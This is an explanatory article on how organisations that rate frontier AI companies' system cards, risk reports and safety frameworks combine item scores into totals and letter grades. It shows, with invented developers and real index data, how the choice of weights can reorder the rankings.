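# How ratings of frontier AI safety reports combine items into one score or letter grade

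## How a safety report becomes one score

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions around them. Outside organisations score these documents and publish the result as a number, a rank or a letter grade. One of the most widely reported ratings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition combined 37 indicators into one grade for each of nine companies, and Anthropic came first with a C+. A reader who sees only the C+ cannot tell how the raters arrived at it, or whether another reasonable way of combining the same evidence would have put a different company first.

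### The documents and their raters

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the form in 2019, and developers still do not agree on what belongs in it. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documentation of five frontier models. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dealt mostly with refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, while Meta's for Llama 4 devoted much of its space to environmental footprint and fine-tuning. They counted 947 different section names across those five models' documentation and another 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

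California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now sets a minimum by requiring developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and what third parties contributed.

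In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models pose and why that risk is acceptable. These reports are newer and much rarer. Anthropic published one on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, separately from that model's system card, and has since made the practice general. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises reports that go beyond capabilities to explain how capabilities, threats and precautions fit together, and that assess the overall level of risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, say the reports are to appear every three to six months. They added, in early 2026, that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead in a structured way.

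A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model poses them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted something similar, by Williams and Freund's count. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

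Comparing scores requires knowing what kind of document was rated. Ratings of system cards mostly grade what a developer disclosed about tests it ran, while ratings of safety frameworks grade what it says it will do. A company can write a strong policy and then do little testing of its models, or the reverse, so the Future of Life Institute's index grades the risk assessments companies carried out separately from the policies they published.

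The raters are mostly non-profits and academics. Besides the Future of Life Institute, they include SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management; a Stanford University group that launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023; and individuals such as Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch.

### Four steps from document to grade

A rater starts by scoring items. An item is the smallest thing a rating scores, such as whether a card reports tests of how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Individual ratings call it an indicator, a criterion or a subsection. Before combining any scores, the rater has to choose the list of items, the scale and the evidence that counts, and each choice can change the result. On a yes-or-no scale, one sentence about cyberattack tests gets the same score as twenty pages. Mamirov and colleagues use three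 levels (detailed, mentioned and absent) and assign them by majority vote of three language models. They accept only public evidence, while the Future of Life Institute also sent companies a survey, which five of the nine returned.

The rater then groups related items into sections, such as everything to do with safeguards, and gives each section a score. In some ratings, sections are called "domains" or "dimensions". The rater also decides how much each item counts. The share an item or section contributes is its weight, and the weights add up to 100%. Weights can be equal, or they can be judgment-based, meaning that raters give more weight to what they think matters most.

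In the third step, the rater combines the section scores into a total. This is usually a weighted average, in which the rater multiplies each section's score by its weight and adds up the products.

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

T is the total, n is the number of sections, and sₖ is the score of section k. All scores must be on the same scale, such as 0 to 100. The weight of section k is wₖ, a fraction, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/n and the formula gives the ordinary average.

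A rating can also apply the same formula to the items within each section, which makes the total an average of averages. An item's share of the total is its weight within the section multiplied by the section's weight. If a section counts for a third of the total and has five equal items, each item is worth 1/5 × 1/3, or about 6.7%. If the section had ten equal items, each would be worth about 3.3%. Raters do not always publish an item's share of the total, and readers seldom calculate it.

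Last, the rater converts the total into a rank or letter grade, which is easier to repeat. Sorting the totals gives a rank. For letter grades, the rater must decide where to set the cutoffs between grades and whether to mark companies against a fixed standard or against each other. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers fixed standards. Anthropic's C+ came from a total of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

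### Two invented developers

Suppose a rater compares the system cards of two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, using twenty items. Ten items concern the model description, such as architecture, training data and intended uses, five concern dangerous-capability tests, and five concern safeguards. An item earns 2 points if the card covers it in detail, 1 if the card only mentions it, and 0 if it is missing.

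On dangerous-capability tests, Alder describes its biological-weapons and cyberattack tests in detail, briefly mentions whether the model could do AI research by itself, and doesn't mention outside testers or how hard its own testers pushed the model to show its full ability. It gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 points out of 10, a section score of 50. Birch covers the first three items in detail and mentions its outside testers, so it gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7 points, or 70. On model description, Alder gets 18 of 20 points and Birch gets 7. On safeguards, Alder gets 4 of 10 and Birch gets 6.

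| Section | Items | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | 10 | 90 | 35 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 5 | 50 | 70 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 40 | 60 |

With equal weights, each section counts for a third:

- Alder: (1/3 × 90) + (1/3 × 50) + (1/3 × 40) = 30 + 16.7 + 13.3 = 60
- Birch: (1/3 × 35) + (1/3 × 70) + (1/3 × 60) = 11.7 + 23.3 + 20 = 55

Alder wins by five points. A second rater reads the same cards, agrees with every item score, but thinks that tests and safeguards are the reason anybody reads a system card. This rater gives model description 20% and the other two sections 40% each:

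- Alder: (0.2 × 90) + (0.4 × 50) + (0.4 × 40) = 18 + 20 + 16 = 54
- Birch: (0.2 × 35) + (0.4 × 70) + (0.4 × 60) = 7 + 28 + 24 = 59

Now Birch wins by five points, though neither developer has changed a word.

A third rater might distrust weights altogether, skip the sections, and simply average the twenty items. Alder then has 18 + 5 + 4 = 27 of 40 points, or 67.5, and Birch has 7 + 7 + 6 = 20, or 50. This looks like the neutral option. But half the items are about model description, so model description makes up half the total, exactly as if the rater had written weights of 50%, 25% and 25%:

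- Alder: (0.5 × 90) + (0.25 × 50) + (0.25 × 40) = 45 + 12.5 + 10 = 67.5
- Birch: (0.5 × 35) + (0.25 × 70) + (0.25 × 60) = 17.5 + 17.5 + 15 = 50

An implicit weight is one that a subject gets only because of how many items cover it or how the items are grouped. Nobody chose this weighting, but it has the largest effect of the three schemes here.

The fourth step can hide a difference between scores. Suppose a B begins at 60 and a C at 50. Under equal section weights, Alder gets a B and Birch a C. Under the safety-heavy weights, both get a C, so a newspaper that prints only the letters would report a tie even though the second rater scored one higher than the other.

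The weights can decide which developer ranks higher here because each leads on at least one section. If Birch had scored at least as high as Alder on every section and higher on one, which is called dominance, no set of weights could have put Alder in front. If tests and safeguards always share the remaining weight equally, the two developers tie when model description has a weight somewhere between a fifth and a third. Alder's total also depends heavily on compensation, the offsetting of low scores by high ones that any average allows, because its 90 for describing the model makes up for its low score for safeguards.

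### Four ways of doing it

Four real ratings cover most of these choices between them:

- The *AI Transparency Atlas* scores model cards and other public documentation, with published weights that favour the safety sections.
- The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers developers' openness in general, well beyond safety, with one hundred items that count the same.
- SaferAI rates safety frameworks only, and uses judged weights inside four dimensions that count equally.
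- The *AI Safety Index* covers company conduct as well as documents, including whistleblower protection and military contracts, and leaves each expert reviewer to decide what matters within a section.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, which has no equivalent in the letter grades of the *AI Safety Index*. Even two ratings on a 0-to-100 scale may measure different things, since a developer may earn points on one for merely disclosing a test and on the other for testing well.

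### Why the total matters

The Future of Life Institute says its grades are meant to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and to create reputational pressure to improve them. Letter grades suit this purpose because they are short enough for the press to repeat. When the July 2026 edition came out, Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported Anthropic's C+, the Cs of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three failing grades, Meta's climb from sixth place to fourth, and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. A month later, eWeek put the top grade in its headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The article also gave the top three companies' decimal scores, warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and suggested treating the index as a benchmark of vendors' governance. Both articles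 mention the six sections and 37 indicators, but neither gives the weight of any of them.

News coverage can also misreport the ranks. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story with reporting by the news agency AFP, listed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The index ranks Z.ai fifth, with a score of 0.88, and DeepSeek eighth, with 0.47. The story had earlier placed xAI seventh, "just ahead" of DeepSeek, so a careful reader could have noticed the error.

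Even an accurate overall grade leaves out most of what a specialist would want to know. Anthropic's C+ is an average over a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the section on preparations for extreme risks from future systems. A bank choosing a supplier and a legislator worried about loss of control would have reason to look at different section grades.

Companies also seem to be taking notice of the ratings. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is not a neutral source, but more than half the companies returned the survey this time, and he says there was little interest at the start. There is firmer evidence that effort raises scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that prepare their own transparency reports and engage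 more with the raters about their disclosures score considerably higher. If so, developers can also use the weights to see where an extra page of documentation would raise their score most. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could concentrate on the heavily weighted safety sections of their scheme and neglect disclosures that count for less but still matter. They think that demanding substantive detail and comparing providers with their peers over time will limit this problem.

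## How to test whether a ranking depends on the weights

Alder ranked above Birch when every section had equal weight, but below it when tests and safeguards had more weight. Anyone can check whether different weights could also change the order in a real rating, usually from the published section scores alone. Most of the methods come from research on composite indexes such as the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards into one score for each country.

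### The gap between two developers

Take two developers, A and B, and let dₖ be A's score on section k minus B's. Since both totals use the same weights, the difference between them is

T_A − T_B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

A's lead in the total is therefore a weighted average of its leads and deficits in the sections. Alder scores 55 points more than Birch on model description, 20 fewer on dangerous-capability tests and 20 fewer on safeguards, so with equal weights it leads by (55 − 20 − 20)/3 = 5 points.

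If A dominates B, every dₖ is zero or positive. Weights are never negative, so the sum cannot be negative and B cannot finish ahead. The two tie only if all the weight falls on sections where they score the same.

If neither dominates and their scores are not identical, at least one gap is positive and at least one is negative. A leads when all the weight is on a section with a positive gap, and B leads when it is all on a section with a negative gap. Less extreme weights can also produce each order, because the total gap changes smoothly with the weights, so giving every other section a little weight leaves the order unchanged.

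*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves the same result and calls a comparison "fully robust" if no weights can reverse it. It also notes that dominance doesn't depend on the scale, as long as a higher score means better. This helps with ratings that give 0, 1 or 2 points per item, since nobody can show that a detailed disclosure is worth exactly twice a passing mention. A developer that scores at least as high as its rival on every item stays ahead or level however many points the rater gives a mention and however the rater groups the items.

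Using 2004 data on 177 countries, Foster and his co-authors found dominance in 69.7% of all pairs, but in only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-ranked countries. Neighbours at the top of a table tend to have different strengths, and those are the pairs readers care about most. A bigger lead is not necessarily safer. Australia was 0.006 ahead of Sweden and dominated it. Iceland led the United States by twice as much, but the United States scored higher on living standards, so a rater who gave living standards enough weight would reverse the order.

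### The break-even weight

When neither developer dominates, the useful question is how far the weights must move before the order changes. The break-even weight answers it for one section at a time. Let w be the weight on section k, and let the other sections keep their relative shares of whatever is left. Write g for A's average gap over those other sections, using those shares. Then

T_A − T_B = w·dₖ + (1 − w)·g

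and the two developers tie when this is zero, which happens at

w* = g / (g − dₖ)

If A leads both on section k and on the rest, no weight between 0 and 100% produces a tie. For Alder and Birch, starting from equal weights:

| Section | Alder's gap | Average gap on the other two | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | +55 | −20 | 20/75 = 26.7% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | −20 | +17.5 | 17.5/37.5 = 46.7% |
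| Safeguards | −20 | +17.5 | 17.5/37.5 = 46.7% |

Alder stays ahead as long as model description counts for more than 26.7% or, if a critic raises only the weight on tests, as long as tests count for less than 46.7%. The smaller the change from the published weights needed to reverse a ranking, the more the ranking depends on them. Here, lowering the weight on model description from 33.3% by less than seven percentage points is enough to end Alder's lead, and two sensible raters might easily disagree by more than that.

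Sometimes a much smaller change in the weights is enough to reorder a ranking. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, studied the Global AI Index, Tortoise Media's ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity. They raised the weight on infrastructure from 11% to 12%, cut the weight on operating environment from 6% to 5%, and left everything else unchanged. Canada and South Korea, fifth and sixth in the published ranking, swapped places.

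For each pair, Foster and his co-authors divide the leader's margin in the total by the sum of that margin and the trailing side's largest lead on any section. For Alder and Birch this is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. If a critic blends the published weights with a different set, Alder stays ahead whatever the critic's weights are, as long as they make up less than 20% of the blend. Iceland's place above the United States scores 27.9%. Ireland's place above Canada scores only 14.3%, although Ireland's margin is 0.006, the same as Australia's over Sweden.

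Checking every conceivable weighting may be too strict, since few people would defend a safety rating that gives safeguards no weight at all. Seth and McGillivray assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and test only the weightings within those limits. This is easy to do by hand because the gap in total score is a linear function of the weights, so its lowest value occurs at one of the extreme weightings the limits permit. If each of the three sections must count for between 20% and 50%, Alder does worst when model description counts for 20%, and it then loses by 5 points. If everyone agreed that model description deserves at least 30%, Alder would lead by at least 2.5 points however the other two weights were set.

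### Random weights

An analyst finds a break-even weight by changing one section's weight and scaling the others to fit. To vary all the weights at once, the analyst can have a computer draw a complete set at random, recalculate every total, record the order, and repeat this thousands of times. The analyst then reports how often each order came up.

Add a third imaginary developer, Cedar, with 60 for model description, 60 for tests and 55 for safeguards. Equal weights put Alder first with 60, Cedar second with 58.3 and Birch third with 55. If every possible weighting is equally likely, the three finish in each place this often:

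| Developer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 49.8% | 4.2% | 46.0% |
| Birch | 40.2% | 6.3% | 53.5% |
| Cedar | 10.0% | 89.5% | 0.5% |

Alder ranks first or last depending on how the rater weights the items, while Cedar ranks second under almost any weights. The equal-weight ranking alone doesn't show this.

Drawing random weights so that every weighting is equally likely takes some care. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (Calès, Chalkis and colleagues, 2018) describes ways to do this for investment portfolios, whose shares, like section weights, cannot be negative and must add up to 100%. One method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each section, takes the negative of its logarithm, and divides each result by the sum of the results. Another, for n sections, places n − 1 random points along a line of length 1 and uses the lengths of the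 n pieces as weights.

Drawing each weight separately between 0 and 1 and then rescaling them to add up to 100% produces more near-equal weightings than the uniform method does. Alder would beat Birch 63.6% of the time with this method, compared with 53.8% with the uniform method. Campello and colleagues draw their weights separately in this way. The choice is legitimate if the analyst thinks near-equal weights are more plausible, but percentages from the two methods are not comparable, so analysts should report which one they used.

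They also built a new ranking from their draws by counting, for each pair of countries, which one ranked higher more often. The United States and China stayed first and second, while the United Kingdom dropped from fourth to seventh.

Alder's 53.8% is the share of weightings that put it ahead of Birch, not the probability that its system card is better. Uniform draws also include many lopsided weightings. With six sections, the heaviest gets about 41% of the weight on average, which is more than most raters would give any section. A developer whose rank changes often in this test may still keep it under every weighting that anyone has proposed, so it makes sense to rerun the test within agreed limits on the weights, discarding the draws that fall outside them.

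### An exact answer for two developers

With only two developers and uniform weights, nobody needs to simulate anything. All the possible weightings of two sections form a line segment, those of three sections form a triangle, and those of four form a tetrahedron. The weightings at which A and B tie make a flat cut through the shape. The share of weightings in which A leads is the portion of the shape on A's side of the cut. Lasserre (2014), in *Volume of slices and sections of the simplex in closed form*, gives a formula for that volume, and dividing by the volume of the whole shape yields

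share in which A leads = Σ dᵢⁿ⁻¹ / ∏ (dᵢ − dⱼ)

The sum runs over the sections i where A's gap is positive. For each i, the product in the denominator runs over every other section j, whether or not A leads on it.

A case with two sections can be used to check the formula. Suppose A leads by a on the first section and trails by b on the second. Only one gap is positive, so the formula gives a share of a/(a + b). If w is the weight on the first section, A leads overall when w·a is greater than (1 − w)·b, which means w must be greater than b/(a + b). These weights take up 1 − b/(a + b) of the range from 0 to 1, which equals a/(a + b) and matches the formula. For example, a developer 30 points ahead on one section and 10 behind on the other leads under three-quarters of all weightings.

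Alder has one positive gap over Birch, so its share is 55²/(75 × 75) = 53.8%. Cedar's gaps over Alder are −30, +10 and +15, which gives two terms:

- for the +10 gap: 10² / ((10 + 30) × (10 − 15)) = −0.5
- for the +15 gap: 15² / ((15 + 30) × (15 − 10)) = 1

The terms add up to 0.5, so Cedar and Alder beat each other equally often. A single term can be negative or greater than 1, and only the sum has a meaning. If two positive gaps are equal, the formula divides by zero. Lasserre avoids this by shifting one of them slightly and taking the limit. In practice, changing a gap of 10 to 10.001 is enough.

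Calès and colleagues compared sampling with exact calculation and prefer the exact formula when there is only one cut, as with two developers. They found sampling fast but inaccurate for small volumes, which in a ranking correspond to orders that rarely occur. Sampling is accurate enough for common orders, since 10,000 draws will normally put an order's share within one percentage point of its true value.

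### Comparing whole rankings

A table of nine developers contains 36 pairs, so an analyst who has tried several weightings may want to summarize the change in the whole ranking with one figure, a rank correlation. Both common versions equal 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Kendall's coefficient compares pairs. It is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Spearman's coefficient compares positions. If D is the difference between a developer's two ranks and there are m developers without ties, it is

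ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (m(m² − 1))

Squaring the differences makes one long fall count for more than several short ones. With five developers:

| Change in the ranking | Pairs reversed | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap, and so do fourth and fifth | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| First falls to last and the others move up | 4 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

Campello and colleagues instead report the share of reversed pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of country pairs reversed between the published Global AI Index and their ranking from random weights was roughly 0.30, which corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.4.

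When a rating has two sections and no ties, one developer dominates another if it ranks higher on both. If the Kendall coefficient between the two section rankings is 0.6, then 80% of pairs are in the same order on both, and no weights can reverse them. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, establish links of this kind between Kendall's coefficient and the proportion of robust comparisons.

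Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still put different developers first. If the top two of nine developers swap places and nothing else changes, Kendall's coefficient is 0.94 and Spearman's is 0.98.

### Leaving out one item

Raters choose the items as well as the weights. A reader can test the choice of items by recalculating the ranking with one item left out at a time. If leaving out one item changes the order, the ranking depends on one judgment about one disclosure, which the reader can then check.

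When a total is an average of section averages, dropping an item on which two developers tie can change the distance between them. Suppose the rater of Alder and Birch drops the item on biological-weapons tests, where both got full marks. Alder's section score falls from 50 to 37.5 and Birch's from 70 to 62.5. Birch's lead on the section grows from 20 points to 25, because each of the four remaining items now counts for a quarter of the section instead of a fifth. Alder's lead in the total therefore shrinks from 5 points to 3.3.

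Another test is to leave out a whole section, which is the same as setting its weight to zero. Without the model description section, Birch leads 65 to 45.

### The best weights for one developer

An analyst can also ask how high a given developer could rank if it chose the weights itself. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) did this for countries in the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers eleven subjects, from housing to work-life balance, and lets website visitors weight each from 0 to 5. For each country, a computer searched for the weights that left the most other countries tied with it or ranked below it. If several sets of weights did equally well, the search chose the one that gave the country the largest lead over the next country down.

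In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some choice of weights. Germany rose from 12th to 1st with weights of 5 for safety, 3 for education, 2 each for income, environment and work-life balance, 1 for jobs and 0 for the other five subjects, though it won by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Poland rose from 26th to 1st when only safety and education counted. Mexico rose from 35th to 7th with all the weight on life satisfaction. Chile, which was weak in nearly every subject, could rise only from 31st to 21st.

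A developer that leads no section may still come first under some weights, which makes the search harder. Cedar is second on all three sections, but with 25% on model description, 10% on tests and 65% on safeguards, it scores 56.75, against 54.75 for Birch and 53.5 for Alder. A developer can also be unable to come first under any weights, even if no single rival beats it on every section. If one developer scores 90 and 20 on two sections, another scores 20 and 90, and a third scores 50 on both, the third never comes first because one of its rivals always has at least 55.

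Many of the winning sets of weights in the Better Life Index give most subjects no weight, and the average country needed only about three subjects. Lorenz and his co-authors suggest requiring a minimum weight on every subject, for the same reason that limits make sense in the random-weight test. Even without limits, if a developer cannot reach the top half under its most favourable weights, the rater's choice of weights is not the reason it ranks in the bottom half.

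### Stated weight and actual influence

A section's influence on the ranking depends on how much developers' scores on it vary, as well as on its weight, so a weight of 30% doesn't necessarily give it 30% of the influence. If every developer scores 40 on a section, that section adds the same number of points to each total and can't change the order at any weight below 100%. It can still change the letter grades, because it moves all the totals towards 40 and may move some of them across a cutoff.

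The most a section can move developers' overall scores apart is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. The three imaginary developers score from 35 to 90 on model description, so at a weight of one third, that section can move them up to 18.3 points apart. The tests section has the same weight, but its scores run only from 50 to 70, so it can move them at most 6.7 points apart.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a section's actual influence as the percentage by which the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if the section's score were held fixed. When the totals rise in a straight line with the section's scores, this is the square of the correlation between the two. Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If scores for publications have seven times the variance of scores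 for each of the other two, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the totals.

Giving all three the same variance does not necessarily equalize their influence. If teaching and administration scores correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the measure is 66% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because correlated sections share their influence. In a safety rating, two sections in which the same developers score well work like one section with double the weight.

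The same thing happens in real indexes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and life expectancy 33%, but the measure was about 80% for both, because countries that do well on one generally do well on the other. In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20%, but its share of the influence was 9% after the six shares were scaled to add up to 100%.

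Adjusting the weights may not make each section's influence match the rater's intention. When Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indexes, four would have needed some negative weights. Applying their measure of influence to frontier AI developers calls for caution. The 2009 index covered 142 countries, but an AI rating may cover fewer than ten companies, so a single outlier can account for most of the variance. The spread of scores on each section is a cruder measure, but readers can get it directly from the published table.

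## AI Transparency Atlas: heavier weights for the safety sections of a model card

Like the rater who put Birch ahead of Alder, Mamirov and colleagues give the most weight to the sections about safety. They published the paper on their *AI Transparency Atlas* in December 2025 and run a website with scores for individual models. The site gives a percentage for every section, so anyone can recalculate the totals under different weights, which they did not do in the paper.

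### How the program scores a model

For each item, which the Atlas calls a subsection, a program writes search queries and runs them through the search service of the AI company Perplexity. One subsection, for example, covers jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The program gathers passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, so a developer can earn points for something it disclosed outside the model card. Three language models then read the passages independently and vote to label the subsection detailed, mentioned or absent. Mamirov and colleagues give no rule for a three-way split. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

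Each subsection has a fixed number of points, and the points add up to 100, so a subsection worth 4 points counts for 4% of the total. With an average of averages, readers would have to work out that share themselves. A section's percentage is the points earned divided by the points available.

The paper and the website give different rules for turning labels into points. In the paper, superficial statements earn less than detailed ones. On the website, Mamirov and colleagues give a subsection all its points if the information is present and none if it is absent. This matters because their first answer to the concern that companies will write to raise their scores is that only substantive detail earns full marks. Under the website's rule, a brief mention could earn as much as a detailed account.

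### What the weights favour

The table lists the eight sections with some of their subsections. The last column gives the weight each section would have if every subsection counted the same.

| Section | Weight | Subsections | Examples, with points | Weight if all subsections were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 | Jailbreaks 4, hallucinations 4, deception 4, red-teaming results 1 | 25.0% |
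| Critical risk | 20% | 5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk 5, cyber risk 5, child safety 4 | 13.9% |
| Model details | 15% | 9 | Architecture 4, overview 3, name of the developer 1 | 25.0% |
| Model data | 15% | 3 | Training dataset 7, data processing 6 | 8.3% |
| Intended use | 10% | 3 | Primary uses 5, out-of-scope uses 3 | 8.3% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 | Inputs 2, outputs 2, token count 2 | 8.3% |
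| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 | Hardware 2, software 2, energy use 1 | 8.3% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 | Risk mitigation 4 | 2.8% |

AI Transparency Atlas gives safety evaluation a quarter of the total weight, the same as its share of the subsections. Compared with weighting all subsections equally, it moves ten percentage points away from model details, mostly to model data and critical risk.

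Some of the weights are hard to explain. Risk mitigations, the section on what a developer does about the dangers it finds, counts for less than the section on inputs and outputs, and AI Transparency Atlas groups it with technical specifications. The training dataset is worth 7 points, the most of any subsection, including the safety tests. The results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, earn 1 point, the same as the developer's name. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has no subsection, although in their conclusion Mamirov and colleagues call it critical for governance and poorly documented.

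The paper also describes the framework throughout as having 23 subsections, but its table and the website both list 36. The scores are unaffected because the points for the 36 subsections add up to 100. However, a reader who calculates the average weight of a subsection from the abstract will get it wrong.

### The case for unequal weights

Mamirov and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat every field of a model card as equally important. They argue that heavier weights on safety draw attention to the gaps that matter most to regulators and others who oversee AI. This is a reasonable argument for giving jailbreak tests more points than a release date, but it isn't enough to decide whether safety evaluation should count for 25% or 40%. They don't show how they derived the weights.

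AI Transparency Atlas sets its own weights, which it could not have taken from its two baselines. The EU AI Act's list of technical documentation required for high-risk systems, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, has nine headings, including the design of the system, its risk management and the plan for monitoring it after release, but it gives no weights. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index counts all its items equally. The baselines can still help in choosing which subjects to include.

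By contrast, *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper about generating model and data cards automatically, gives every field in its index of card completeness the same weight to prevent "systematic bias". The score instead varies with confidence in the information, from 0.25 for low confidence to 1 for certain. Even with equal weights, the choice of fields creates implicit weights.

Mamirov and colleagues also claim that weighting revealed high-risk blind spots that were "invisible under unweighted scoring". Their main evidence is that the 50 models together lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these subsections is worth 4 points, so under the all-or-nothing rule 37 of the 50 models had no documentation of deception tests, 31 had none on hallucinations and 29 had none on child safety.

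Those gaps are large, but they can be found without weights, by counting the models that documented nothing. Points lost also depend on the weights as much as on the gaps. If none of the 50 models had documented its red-teaming results, that subsection would have lost only 50 points and ranked far below deception.

An unweighted tally elsewhere in the paper also shows safety lagging. In a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, more than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability. AI Transparency Atlas doesn't publish any model's total without weights or with a different set of weights, so it doesn't directly test the claim.

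### Eight models under three weightings

On 3 April 2026 the website listed 48 models, and the first page of the list gave section percentages for eight of them, which allows a partial test. All eight had 100% for inputs and outputs and for risk mitigations. Their percentages for the other six sections were as follows.

| Model | Safety evaluation | Critical risk | Model details | Model data | Intended use | Implementation |
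|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100 | 80 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 70 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76 | 70 | 100 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 72 | 70 | 80 | 86.7 | 70 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 60 | 80 | 83.3 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 64 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44 | 45 | 100 | 86.7 | 50 | 100 |
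| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 16 | 55 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 70 | 40 |

With the published weights, Gemini 3 Pro scores 86 points: 19 for safety evaluation, 14 for critical risk, 15 for model details, 13 for model data, 10 for intended use, 6 for inputs and outputs, 5 for implementation and 4 for risk mitigations. Equal weighting gives each of the eight sections 12.5%. The third weighting uses only safety evaluation and critical risk, in their published ratio of 25 to 20.

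| Model | Published weights | Equal section weights | Safety evaluation and critical risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 93.5 (1st) | 90.0 (2nd) | 95.6 (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 87.0 (2nd) | 83.8 (5th) | 91.1 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.0 (3rd) | 91.6 (1st) | 73.3 (4th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.0 (4th) | 84.8 (4th) | 71.1 (5th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 (5th) | 85.4 (3rd) | 68.9 (6th) |
| Grok 3 | 75.5 (6th) | 75.5 (7th) | 80.0 (3rd) |
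| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 (7th) | 78.2 (6th) | 44.4 (7th) |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.0 (8th) | 70.1 (8th) | 33.3 (8th) |

*Own calculation from the section percentages on the Atlas website, copy of 3 April 2026. Ranks are among these eight models only.*

Equal section weights reverse the order of 6 of the 28 pairs of models in the published ranking. GPT-5 falls from second to fifth, and Gemini 3 Pro overtakes Grok 4 for first place. Much of the change comes from the section on implementation and sustainability, where Gemini 3 Pro has 100% and the other two have 40%. That 60-point gap lowers the total scores of Grok 4 and GPT-5 relative to Gemini 3 Pro by 3 points at the published weight of 5%, and by 7.5 points at the equal weight of 12.5%. Few people read safety documents to find out which software framework a developer used, so the published weights look better than equal weights here.

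Dropping the six other sections reverses only 3 pairs, all involving Grok 3, which rises from sixth to third because it has full marks for critical risk. The order is the same if the two safety sections count 50% each. The published ranking is therefore closer to a pure safety ranking than to one that weights all sections equally, presumably by design.

Safety evaluation can separate two of these models the most, by up to 21 points, because its scores run from 16 to 100 and it has a weight of 25%. Critical risk can separate them by up to 11 points, and each of the other sections by at most 6. Risk mitigations is a single yes-or-no item that all eight models pass, so its low weight makes no difference to their order. The section would need harder questions to distinguish developers.

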